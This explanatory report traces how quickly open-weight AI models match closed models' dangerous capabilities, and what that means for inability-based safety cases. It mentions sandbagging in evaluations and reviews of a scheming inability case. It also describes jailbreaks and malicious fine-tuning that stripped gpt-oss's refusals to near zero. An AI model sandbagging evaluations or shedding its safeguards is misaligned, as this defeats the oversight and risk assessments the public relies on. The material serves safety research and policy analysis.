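# How quickly open-weight AI models match the dangerous capabilities of closed models, and what this does to inability arguments

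## Inability arguments, safeguard triggers and the open-weight lag

An AI model is, for most practical purposes, its weights, the numbers learned in training. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes those numbers, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and train it further. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI in China release models this way, and OpenAI released one, gpt-oss, in August 2025. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Users reach it through an interface that the developer controls, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse, ban accounts or take the model down.

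The strongest models have generally been closed, and open-weight models have reached the same level later. The length of this lag now matters for safety. Until about 2025, the usual argument that a model would not help anyone cause a catastrophe was that it wasn't capable enough. Leading closed developers then found that they could no longer make this argument about some dangers, so they added safeguards to their models. The developer of an open-weight model at the same level cannot enforce any safeguards on it.

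### The inability argument

Engineers who build nuclear plants and aircraft often have to justify them with a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. The developer bears the burden of proof, and reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them. Aircraft makers can rely on a detailed design specification, but AI developers mostly can't, because nobody writes a model's capabilities into it line by line. Developers discover those capabilities after training (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*). A safety case for AI therefore relies heavily on tests of what the model can do.

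The simplest thing such tests could show is that the model cannot do the harm at all. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out a standard form for this inability argument. It has six premises:

1. A red team, meaning people who play the part of attackers, has identified strategies by which users or the model itself could cause the unacceptable outcome if the model were under no restrictions.
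2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, which are safe to run and which a model would have to pass if it were able to carry out those strategies.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, that is, further training aimed at passing them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has on these tasks.
5. The model will go on failing them for as long as it is deployed, even as it learns or as people modify it.
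6. The red team is competitive with real users, and with the model, at finding harmful strategies.

For a terrorist who asks a chatbot for a bioweapon recipe, one example proxy is scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. For a model that earns money and copies itself across the internet, the example is opening an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, without help. A model that can carry out the strategy must be able to pass the proxy, so failing the proxy rules the strategy out. Passing it proves very little, because a model that can answer questions about pathogens may still be unable to help someone grow one.

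The premise about fine-tuning concerns elicitation, the use of prompting, tools or further training to find the most a model can do. Developers can prove that a model has an ability by demonstrating it once, but proving that it lacks one is much harder. The model may solve the task by a route that the training examples don't show, the examples may be too few or too uniform, or the training run may fail to converge. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training. Clymer and colleagues treat supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from human demonstrations, as the gold standard, but admit that its assumptions are poorly understood. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) adds that when the model itself is the suspected attacker, the argument has to hold even if the model is motivated to do the harm and nothing else prevents it.

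Developers who publish weights will find it hard to show that a model will remain incapable of causing harm. Models improve after release as users find better prompts and build scaffolding, the software that lets a model plan, call tools and check its own work. Clymer and colleagues offer two ways to deal with this. A developer can keep testing the model and withdraw it if it becomes dangerous, which works only if nobody else holds the weights. Or it can forecast the improvements and show a margin of safety, the distance between what the model can do now and the level at which it would be dangerous. Evaluators can estimate the margin by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and seeing how hard a version it can complete. GPT-2, a primitive language model from 2019, had a very large margin.

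Buhl and colleagues give figures for this in an illustrative safety case. Their sketch allows for one year of expected gains from scaffolding and prompting, plus the gains from further training with over a tenth of the computing power spent on the original run. Once real improvements use up that buffer, the developer must write a new safety case. If the new case fails, the developer of a closed model can shut the model down, but the developer of an open-weight model can't shut down the copies other people have downloaded.

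Inability arguments are attractive because they hold whatever anyone does with the model. Clymer and colleagues, who formalised the argument in 2024, say the claim must be true even if the model were open-sourced and every restriction removed. They rate the method's maximum strength as "strong", meaning that it could bring catastrophic risk below an acceptable level without help from any other argument. They also rate its practicality as strong, or moderate to strong in their more detailed discussion, because of doubts about fine-tuning. They rate its scalability as weak, meaning that they expected the argument to stop working before AI systems can automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, in at least one of the world's ten largest economies. A system that useful would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

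### Why the other arguments need secured weights

Clymer and colleagues explain the alternatives with a robber and a diamond. Perhaps the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, which is inability. Perhaps the robber is in jail, which is control: the model could do the harm, but monitoring, filters or isolation prevent it. Or the robber is someone who does not steal. That is trustworthiness, the claim that a capable model reliably behaves as intended. (They add deference, in which credible AI advisers vouch for the system, but it rests on first showing that the advisers are trustworthy.)

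Both control and trustworthiness arguments list secured weights as a prerequisite. Control arguments need them because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the filters and monitors. Trustworthiness arguments need them because the model's good behaviour comes from training, and further training can remove it. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, note that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies once the weights are out, and that a small number of harmful training examples can undo it. One competent team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model, which people without the skill to do this themselves can then download.

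Publishing the weights therefore removes two of the three main arguments at once, and leaves inability carrying nearly all the load.

Closed developers can fall back on control measures when an inability argument is weak, and there are signs that they are doing so. Google DeepMind wrote an inability case about scheming, the covert pursuit by a model of its own goals. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), outside reviewers concluded that the headline claim was broader than the evidence supported. They also objected that the case treated a lack of either stealth or situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) as enough, although a model with situational awareness and no stealth could still do severe harm. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on the DeepMind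 case and relies heavily on control measures. It says that there is a strong case for deleting the inability branch, and many of the objections it lists would defeat an inability argument that stood alone. An open-weight developer facing the same objections could not drop the inability argument and rely on control measures instead.

### One branch of a cyber safety case

The six premises are abstract, so an example that runs from the top claim down to a test score is useful. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), which has co-authors from the UK government's AI Safety Institute, gives one for cyberattacks. The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It is divided into a claim about conventional attacks, which experts understand from experience, and a claim about novel attacks, which nobody has seen yet.

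On the conventional side, they write risk models, each consisting of an attacker, a method and a target. In their worked example, a "technical non-expert" uses the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. This person might be a data analyst with a budget of up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The worry is uplift, meaning that the model's help lets the analyst perform like a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. They start with the easiest harmful scenarios because a model that can't enable those is unlikely to enable the difficult ones.

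Nobody can responsibly test this on a real power grid, so the next step uses proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use two suites of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player must break into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string. One suite measures how well the player finds vulnerabilities (the file and lines of code that contain the flaw), and the other measures how well the player exploits them. Grading is easy because the player either has the string or doesn't. Setting the pass mark is harder because it should separate the non-expert's level from the apprentice's, which means finding out how real people at each level perform with only internet search. Volunteers in a study may not try as hard as a criminal would, or in the same way.

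An inability argument ultimately rests on a result such as "the model did not score higher than the apprentice baseline on the vulnerability discovery suite". It also needs the claim that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model. They may have tried too little, with poor prompts or no tools, or the model may have been sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose. For the most demanding risk models, the evaluators should keep improving prompts, scaffolding and fine-tuning until further effort brings little improvement. Even then, a well-funded state might get more out of the same weights by training on a private collection of vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues address this by setting the threshold conservatively, which leaves a margin of safety.

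They remark that a developer cannot effectively take an open-source system offline, because people copy and redistribute it, and that its safety case may therefore need more foresight and more future-proof risk modelling. Their own template supports a stronger conclusion. Its branch on novel attacks rests on evidence that the developer monitors for new attacks, will revise the case when one appears, and can respond effectively, if necessary by promptly taking the system offline. An open release removes the evidence of effective response and greatly weakens the evidence of monitoring, so roughly half of the top-level claim loses its support even if the system passes every test on the conventional side.

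### Thresholds, and safeguards that start from doubt

Companies' own policies set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability below which they treat a model as too weak to require stronger safeguards. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, compared the twelve policies that companies had published and found thresholds in nine. The thresholds most often cover cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and help with biological weapons. Some policies also cover autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to new servers and earns the money to stay there. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a similar commitment.

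These thresholds describe what people could do with a model's help, rather than scores on a test. One of Anthropic's is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and deploy weapons of mass destruction. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. No benchmark directly measures whether a model meets either threshold.

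The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capabilities as an indirect proxy for risk in its *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), though a more direct one than the computing power used in training. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of open release, calls a capability threshold "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule". Two equally capable models can deserve different release policies if, say, attackers already have a substitute for one of them.

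A trigger occurs when a developer judges that a model has reached a threshold, or cannot rule it out, and applies the safeguards. Often the developer simply cannot rule it out, so a trigger does not necessarily show that the model can do the dangerous thing. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model close to a threshold fails that condition even if nobody has shown that it has reached it.

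When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the policy in February, it said that pre-set capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to argue that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models come out before such studies finish. Meanwhile, it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

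Once a model passes the proxy tasks, developers can no longer argue that it is incapable, but they remain mostly uncertain whether it is dangerous. Anthropic's current rules seem to expect inability arguments to weaken in the same way for sabotage by AI systems themselves. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) accepts a safety case that may at first "rely heavily on capability limitations", and looks for monitoring and evidence about the model's inclinations as the risk becomes harder to rule out.

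### Defining the lag

The same policy observes that what matters to society is the risk from all developers together. A developer-level inability claim is that one company's own model lacks a dangerous capability, and it can be true while a rival's model with that capability is free to download. The ecosystem-level inability claim is that no model usable without enforced safeguards has the capability. This claim remains true if a closed model with effective safeguards gains the capability, but becomes false as soon as an open-weight model does.

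So the quantity of interest is a difference between two dates. Pick a capability level *c*. Let T_closed(*c*) be the release date of the first closed model at that level or above, and T_open(*c*) the release date of the first open-weight model there. The lag is

L(*c*) = T_open(*c*) − T_closed(*c*).

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applies essentially this formula to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In June 2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2 stood at 51 on the index. The first closed model to get that far, GPT-5.4, had come out 3.4 months before it, so L(51) was 3.4 months. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, stood at 60. The nine points between 51 and 60 are a distance in capability, and they don't convert into months by any fixed rate.

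The lag for a level of 60 was still unknown in June because no open-weight model had reached it. It would be at least as long as the time that had already passed since the first closed model reached that level. Averages over the levels that open models have matched leave out such cases, so they can understate the lag at the highest levels.

Measuring the lag from release dates is also only a convention. A closed developer has its model before the public does, sometimes well before, and this measure may never count a model that the developer withholds from general release.

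### Three things people call "matching"

Most of the disagreement about whether open models have caught up is about what *c* measures. Often it is a score on a general index. By that measure, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average difference in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The choice of index also matters. The post *How far do open weights trail the frontier* used Epoch's index to redraw a chart based on the Artificial Analysis index, and the two charts differed noticeably.

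A general index includes abilities that have little to do with weapons or hacking, and the lag may differ from one ability to another. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports a lag of six to seven months in October 2026 on an index of cyber capabilities alone, and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. These figures come from different months and models, so the comparison is loose. Still, applying the four-month figure to cyberattacks would be rash.

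An equal score on a test of the dangerous capability is a closer kind of match. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. On questions about the tacit knowledge and troubleshooting that biological work requires, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. Open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models of either kind came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These scores are close to parity, but that could also mean the test had stopped separating strong models from very strong ones.

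The third sense is meeting the threshold itself, so that a person with a science degree could use the open model to do what the policy describes. Equal test scores don't establish this, for the same reason that passing a proxy task doesn't. But if the closed developer triggered its safeguards because it was unsure whether its model met the threshold, the same doubt applies to an open model with the same scores. Anyone measuring the lag between triggers therefore has to apply the same standard to both models, and can't demand a demonstrated weapon from the open model when nobody demanded one from the closed model.

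If a closed model's developer can no longer make an inability argument because the model passed a set of tests, the argument also fails for an open-weight model that passes the same tests, whether or not either model could really help build a weapon. The open-weight model's score on release day is also only a lower bound on its capability. Tse and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could extract from it through fine-tuning, while they allow a closed model's assessment to count its safeguards. They conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a misuse threshold at a lower level of as-released capability than a closed one. On that view, an open-weight model can reach the threshold before it matches the closed model's score, so measuring the lag by when the scores become equal overestimates it.

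## 2023 to January 2025: a lag of about a year, then DeepSeek-R1

Before 2025, it made little practical difference whether an open-weight model had only matched a closed model's scores or had reached a threshold for dangerous capabilities, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not think their own best models had reached one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests for catastrophic risk, then rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical on cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company could release a model only if it rated Medium or lower with its safeguards in place. In the safety report for its o1 model, dated 5 December 2024, OpenAI (2024) made an inability argument, writing that its models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats" because this takes hands-on laboratory skills that the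 models cannot replace.

Meta also relied on inability, but less explicitly. It published the weights of its Llama models under a policy that banned military and other harmful uses, but TIME pointed out in late 2024 that such bans are hard to enforce once people have downloaded a model. Reuters had just reported that Chinese research institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built a military tool on an old version of Llama. If Meta couldn't enforce its rules, the main reason to think Llama wouldn't help anyone cause a catastrophe was that it wasn't capable enough.

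Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held a general version of this view. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that open-weight models are fine up to a certain scale, and recalled saying the same to the US Senate in 2023.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In late 2023, open models such as Llama 2 and Falcon were widely believed to trail the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *ChatGPT's One-year Anniversary* (2023). The best open models already beat GPT-3.5-turbo on some standard benchmarks, but GPT-4 was well ahead.

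Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that the best open model was about a year behind the best closed models. According to TIME, the researchers analysed hundreds of notable models released since 2018 and compared the scores of the top open and closed models on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They also compared the computing power used in training, which had historically been a good proxy for capability. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

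*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) puts the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Comparing models by compute can also exaggerate the lag, since open developers sometimes get the same performance from less computing power. Using a different method, yaroslavvb puts DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model from December 2024, 9.8 months behind the first closed model at its level, which is close to Epoch's figure. But Epoch later used a combined index and found an average lag of only three months for January 2023 to October 2025, as Edwards and Emberson (2026) note in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. "About a year" was a reasonable summary of the evidence in 2024, but the lag was never constant enough to plan around.

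People did plan around the lag, though. Epoch's researchers said it gave policymakers and AI companies time to assess new capabilities before they appeared in open models. Elizabeth Seger of the think tank Demos told TIME that if the gap kept widening, frontier safety work could mostly ignore open models, because anything dangerous would appear first in closed ones, which are easier to regulate. If it narrowed, she said, governments would have to think much harder about whether and when to regulate open development, which has no central party to regulate.

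Amodei similarly reasoned that if the United States led China by two years, its developers could spend perhaps six months of that lead making their own models safe.

TIME expected that Meta's next model, Llama 4, might shrink the gap. DeepSeek shrank it before Llama 4 came out. Özcan and colleagues note that Llama 4 was disappointing when it was released.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. These were reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. At first they widened the gap between closed and open models. According to Epoch AI, o1 beat the best downloadable model at the time, Microsoft's Phi-4, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 29 points on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark.

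On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with open weights, under the permissive MIT licence. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, compared it with the version of o1 from 17 December:

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics for high-school students | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems | 97.3% | 96.4% |
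| Codeforces | Contest programming (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 was level with o1 in mathematics and contest programming, a little behind in science and far behind in factual recall. DeepSeek's researchers had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so they copied its scores from OpenAI's reports instead of testing it themselves. They also acknowledged that their filters could not catch paraphrased test questions in the training data. The 2025 AIME mathematics competition is a fairer test because R1 could not have seen it in training. R1 solved 75% of it and o1 solved 80%, so R1 was still close to o1.

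R1 appeared a little over four months after o1-preview, the first model of its kind, and less than seven weeks after the full o1. Both lags are well under a year and shorter than the six months that Amodei hoped to spend on safety.

However, the result doesn't hold on every kind of task. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* looks at WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems on which open models had needed more than a year to reach GPT-4's level. R1 did not catch up with the closed reasoning models on this benchmark. An improved R1 in May 2025 still fell short of o1, and several other Chinese models then roughly matched DeepSeek but did not surpass it. Eleven months after the first reasoning models came out, no open model had matched o1 on these tasks. By contrast, *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that the gap was smallest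 around the release of R1. R1 seems to have caught up mainly on problems whose answers a computer can check, the kind DeepSeek had trained it on.

### A published recipe

DeepSeek published the training method along with the weights. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model that had so far learned mainly to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The model made 16 attempts at each problem in mathematics, coding or logic. A simple program rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer and for laying out its reasoning in the required format. The method then compared each attempt with the others in its group:

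A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, and G is the number of attempts in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. Because the baseline comes from the group itself, DeepSeek did not need to train a second large model to estimate how good each attempt was.

The model had no human-written solutions to imitate at this stage, yet its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The output of this version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek added thousands of readable examples, more fine-tuning and a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. DeepSeek estimates that the computing time for all of this cost about $294,000, not counting the much larger cost of the base model.

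DeepSeek then passed the ability on to smaller models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It collected 800,000 examples generated with R1 and fine-tuned six existing open models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.6% on AIME 2024. A Qwen model of the same size trained directly with reinforcement learning, for more than 10,000 steps, reached only 47%.

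The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, against 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger closed model that does not reason at length. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, it scored 33.8%, against 49.9% for GPT-4o. Distillation had taught it to work through mathematics problems but had not given it a comparable grasp of science, so a distilled model may not have its teacher's knowledge of fields such as biology. Still, any developer with a decent base model could now copy R1's method or train on its outputs without having to rediscover what OpenAI had found.

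### Why R1 did not match a dangerous level

OpenAI's ratings of o1 don't support the view that, with R1, an open-weight model caught up with a dangerous closed one. The company rated o1 Medium overall, the same as o1-preview, with Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy.

The Medium rating in biology meant that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI considered the risk limited because such experts already know a great deal. In cybersecurity, o1 did no better than o1-preview. Given 12 attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge, it solved 46% at the high-school level and 13% at each of the college and professional levels.

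OpenAI gave o1 the same ratings with and without its safety training, so o1's Medium rating did not depend on refusals, which anyone can train out of an open-weight model. If R1 was about as capable as o1, it too would have rated about Medium with its restrictions removed.

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025. The *o3 mini system card* again gives a rating of Medium overall before safeguards, although the rating for autonomy had risen from Low to Medium. In a ChinaTalk interview published on 5 February as *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025), Amodei said that Anthropic was still at the second of its AI Safety Levels, whose security measures are fairly ordinary for a technology company. The third level has stronger safeguards. Neither company's models had reached a level that triggered stronger safeguards, so there was no such level for R1 to match, although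 it did match o1 in much of general reasoning.

R1's Medium rating could be too low or too high. OpenAI described its own tests as a lower bound on what o1 could do. METR tested an earlier version of o1 and found that adapting the scaffolding improved the results significantly. It estimated that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, caused by problems such as misusing the tools provided. Better elicitation might therefore have shown more dangerous capabilities in o1, and so in R1. But R1's rating is inferred from general benchmarks, and its weaker scores in science and factual recall suggest that, if anything, it knew less biology than o1.

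OpenAI also called o1's biology result a possible leading indicator and said it was strengthening its safeguards to be ready before any model reached High. The safeguards included blocking unsafe use with classifiers and suspending users who misuse the model, neither of which works on downloaded weights.

### Early safety tests of R1

Testers quickly found that R1 refused very little. Researchers at Cisco reported that it blocked none of their harmful prompts, though these did not cover bioweapons.

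Amodei told ChinaTalk that Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about bioweapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. DeepSeek's model did worse than basically any other Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information. But Amodei added, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way." He thought they might be later that year or the next, and that DeepSeek should take the concern seriously.

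Outsiders could not check this result. Amodei did not say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested or give technical details. Neither company answered questions from TechCrunch, whose report All Global News carried as *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek's Bioweapons Data Safety Test Performance*. In the same interview, Amodei also argued for tighter controls on chip exports to China. One Chinese commentator quoted in ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto* agreed that AI safety is important but warned against using it as a shield for technological hegemony.

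DeepSeek itself later reported similar findings on refusals. In a safety report that uses data from April 2025, Guo and colleagues asked R1 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics. Without any outer filter, 25.2% of its answers were unsafe. When they added jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the share rose to 85.9%. For o1 it rose only from 9% to 12.1%, but the comparison favours o1 because its results include whatever outer filters OpenAI had in place.

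DeepSeek's filter reduced R1's share of unsafe responses under jailbreaks to 4.3%. The filter checks each user's messages against a list of keywords and sends suspicious conversations to another model for review. DeepSeek runs the filter on its own service and recommends that others build something similar, but someone who downloads R1 to misuse it can leave the filter out. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1's better reasoning makes any dangerous plans it produces more workable.

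Because these tests measured only whether R1 would answer, and not how much its answers would help anyone grow a pathogen, they were not evidence against the argument that R1 was too weak to be dangerous. Direct biology tests of later R1 versions soon challenged that argument more strongly.

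## 2025 to 2026: open models and the biology thresholds

In February 2025 Amodei did not think that any current model was "literally dangerous" in biology. By the end of May, Anthropic could no longer rule this out for its own newest model, and within another ten weeks OpenAI and Google DeepMind could not rule it out for theirs. All three companies kept these models closed and added safeguards. In early August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, after trying to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it.

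### Three triggers in ten weeks

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under the safeguards of its third AI Safety Level, ASL-3, which none of its earlier models had needed. The company wrote in *Activating ASL-3 Protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. Its tests of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had suggested that the threshold was near, and it preferred to have the safeguards running before it was sure they were needed. It said it might remove them if later tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

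The most direct evidence came from a trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups could also use Claude Opus 4 or Claude Sonnet 4 without safeguards. Each group had eight to ten members. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte gave the control group an average of 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, each plus or minus 13 points, an uplift of 2.53 times. The smaller Sonnet 4 gave an uplift of 1.70 times. Every participant made critical mistakes. Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and one of five times or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, but too close to the limit for Anthropic to rule out that it had reached the biology threshold.

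These figures are very uncertain. If the control group's average shifted by up to 13 points in either direction and the Opus 4 score stayed the same, the uplift could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.3 times, which spans both the acceptable and the dangerous range. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the upper limit, five times a baseline of 25%, is 125%. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a raw gain of 0.8, would have required 105%. No model could have met either criterion unless scores can go above 100%.

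Other tests gave conflicting results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the capability and a score above 80% as evidence of it. With five attempts allowed, Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, it beat experts on only 17, compared with 18 for Sonnet 3.7 and a threshold of 27. Deloitte's red team thought that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but that its errors would have stopped many people from succeeding.

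On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks with many steps, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged in the *ChatGPT Agent* system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that earlier models had already been close to High, and that several recent improvements, though each looked minor, could together take a model over the threshold.

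On most of OpenAI's own biology tests, ChatGPT Agent did about as well as o3, the company's reasoning model from April. But when SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biosecurity tests for AI, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depend on a thorough search of the literature, it answered four, while o3 had averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts also spent three to five hours each with a version that does not refuse requests. They rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10, but found mistakes that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars. They thought the agent would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields who already had laboratory experience. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills and judgement, though the experts worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

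*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* notes that OpenAI's safety argument depended for the first time on safeguards and not just on a lack of dangerous capabilities.

Google DeepMind followed on 1 August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Under its policy, an "alert threshold" on tests gives early warning that a model may be nearing a "critical capability level". Here, that level means giving a poorly resourced actor significant help that substantially increases the ability to cause mass casualties. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model reached the alert threshold, and the company needed further study to decide whether it had reached the critical level. The evidence was that scores on multiple-choice tests had risen and that experts judged some answers to be more precise and potentially actionable, though not consistently. Google DeepMind added safeguards,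 including usage monitoring and account bans, and kept its threat models secret.

So one developer reported that its model had reached an alert, but none reported reaching the dangerous level. OpenAI used similar wording a year later, when its *GPT-5.6 August update* (August 2026) still described the company as "treating" its new models as High in biology, and by then in cybersecurity too.

### How OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous

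Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models mostly estimated potential harm by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. This tells you little about a model that anyone can retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead trained the larger gpt-oss model, with 120 billion parameters, to be as dangerous as they could make it, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

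OpenAI considered an attack by a technically skilled group with good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. Such a group could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it much further. OpenAI simulated this attacker using its own best reinforcement-learning methods.

OpenAI first used a short round of reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, with no loss on general benchmarks. For biology, OpenAI then trained the model to use a web browser while it reasoned, because browsing had helped earlier models on biology tests. The training data combined public biology question sets, OpenAI's internal ones and a new synthetic set for debugging laboratory procedures, the model's weakest skill. To make the synthetic set, OpenAI used o3 to insert mistakes into existing procedures, then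 trained gpt-oss to find them. Assembling some of this data took more expertise than a novice would have, so the result should be closer to an upper bound for novices.

They compared the result with a version of o3 that does not refuse, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528 (the improved R1 of May 2025), Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. This is how the fine-tuned gpt-oss did:

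| Test | What it measures | Against o3 | Against other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on practitioners' know-how | 1 point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a threat | Lower | Within noise of all three |
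| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining why an experiment failed | Lower | Significantly higher |
| Four SecureBio tests, on average | Virology, pathogens, molecular biology and rare expertise | About equal | About 3–5 points above R1-0528 with browsing |

SecureBio had finished its analysis before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so neither appears in the last row.

TroubleshootingBench is probably the hardest of these to game. Scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used themselves and that nobody could find online, then added questions about what goes wrong when someone performs a step badly. Twelve other experts set the human baseline on 52 of the questions. On ProtocolQA, the fine-tuned model was still below the expert baseline of 54%, despite training aimed at this skill. On the long-answer test, where experts score roughly 20%, the fine-tuned version beat the experts, but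 the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused everything, so a refusal test would have missed this capability.

Wallace and colleagues also looked for easier gains, but letting several copies of the model vote on an answer did not help. They then checked whether filtering had weakened the model, since OpenAI had removed hazardous biology from the training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. Apparently it had not, because the closed model o4-mini, which has similar general scores and was trained without the same halving, did about equally well on biology. This result gives little support to an inability argument based on filtering, although it also suggests that an attacker would gain little by putting the data back.

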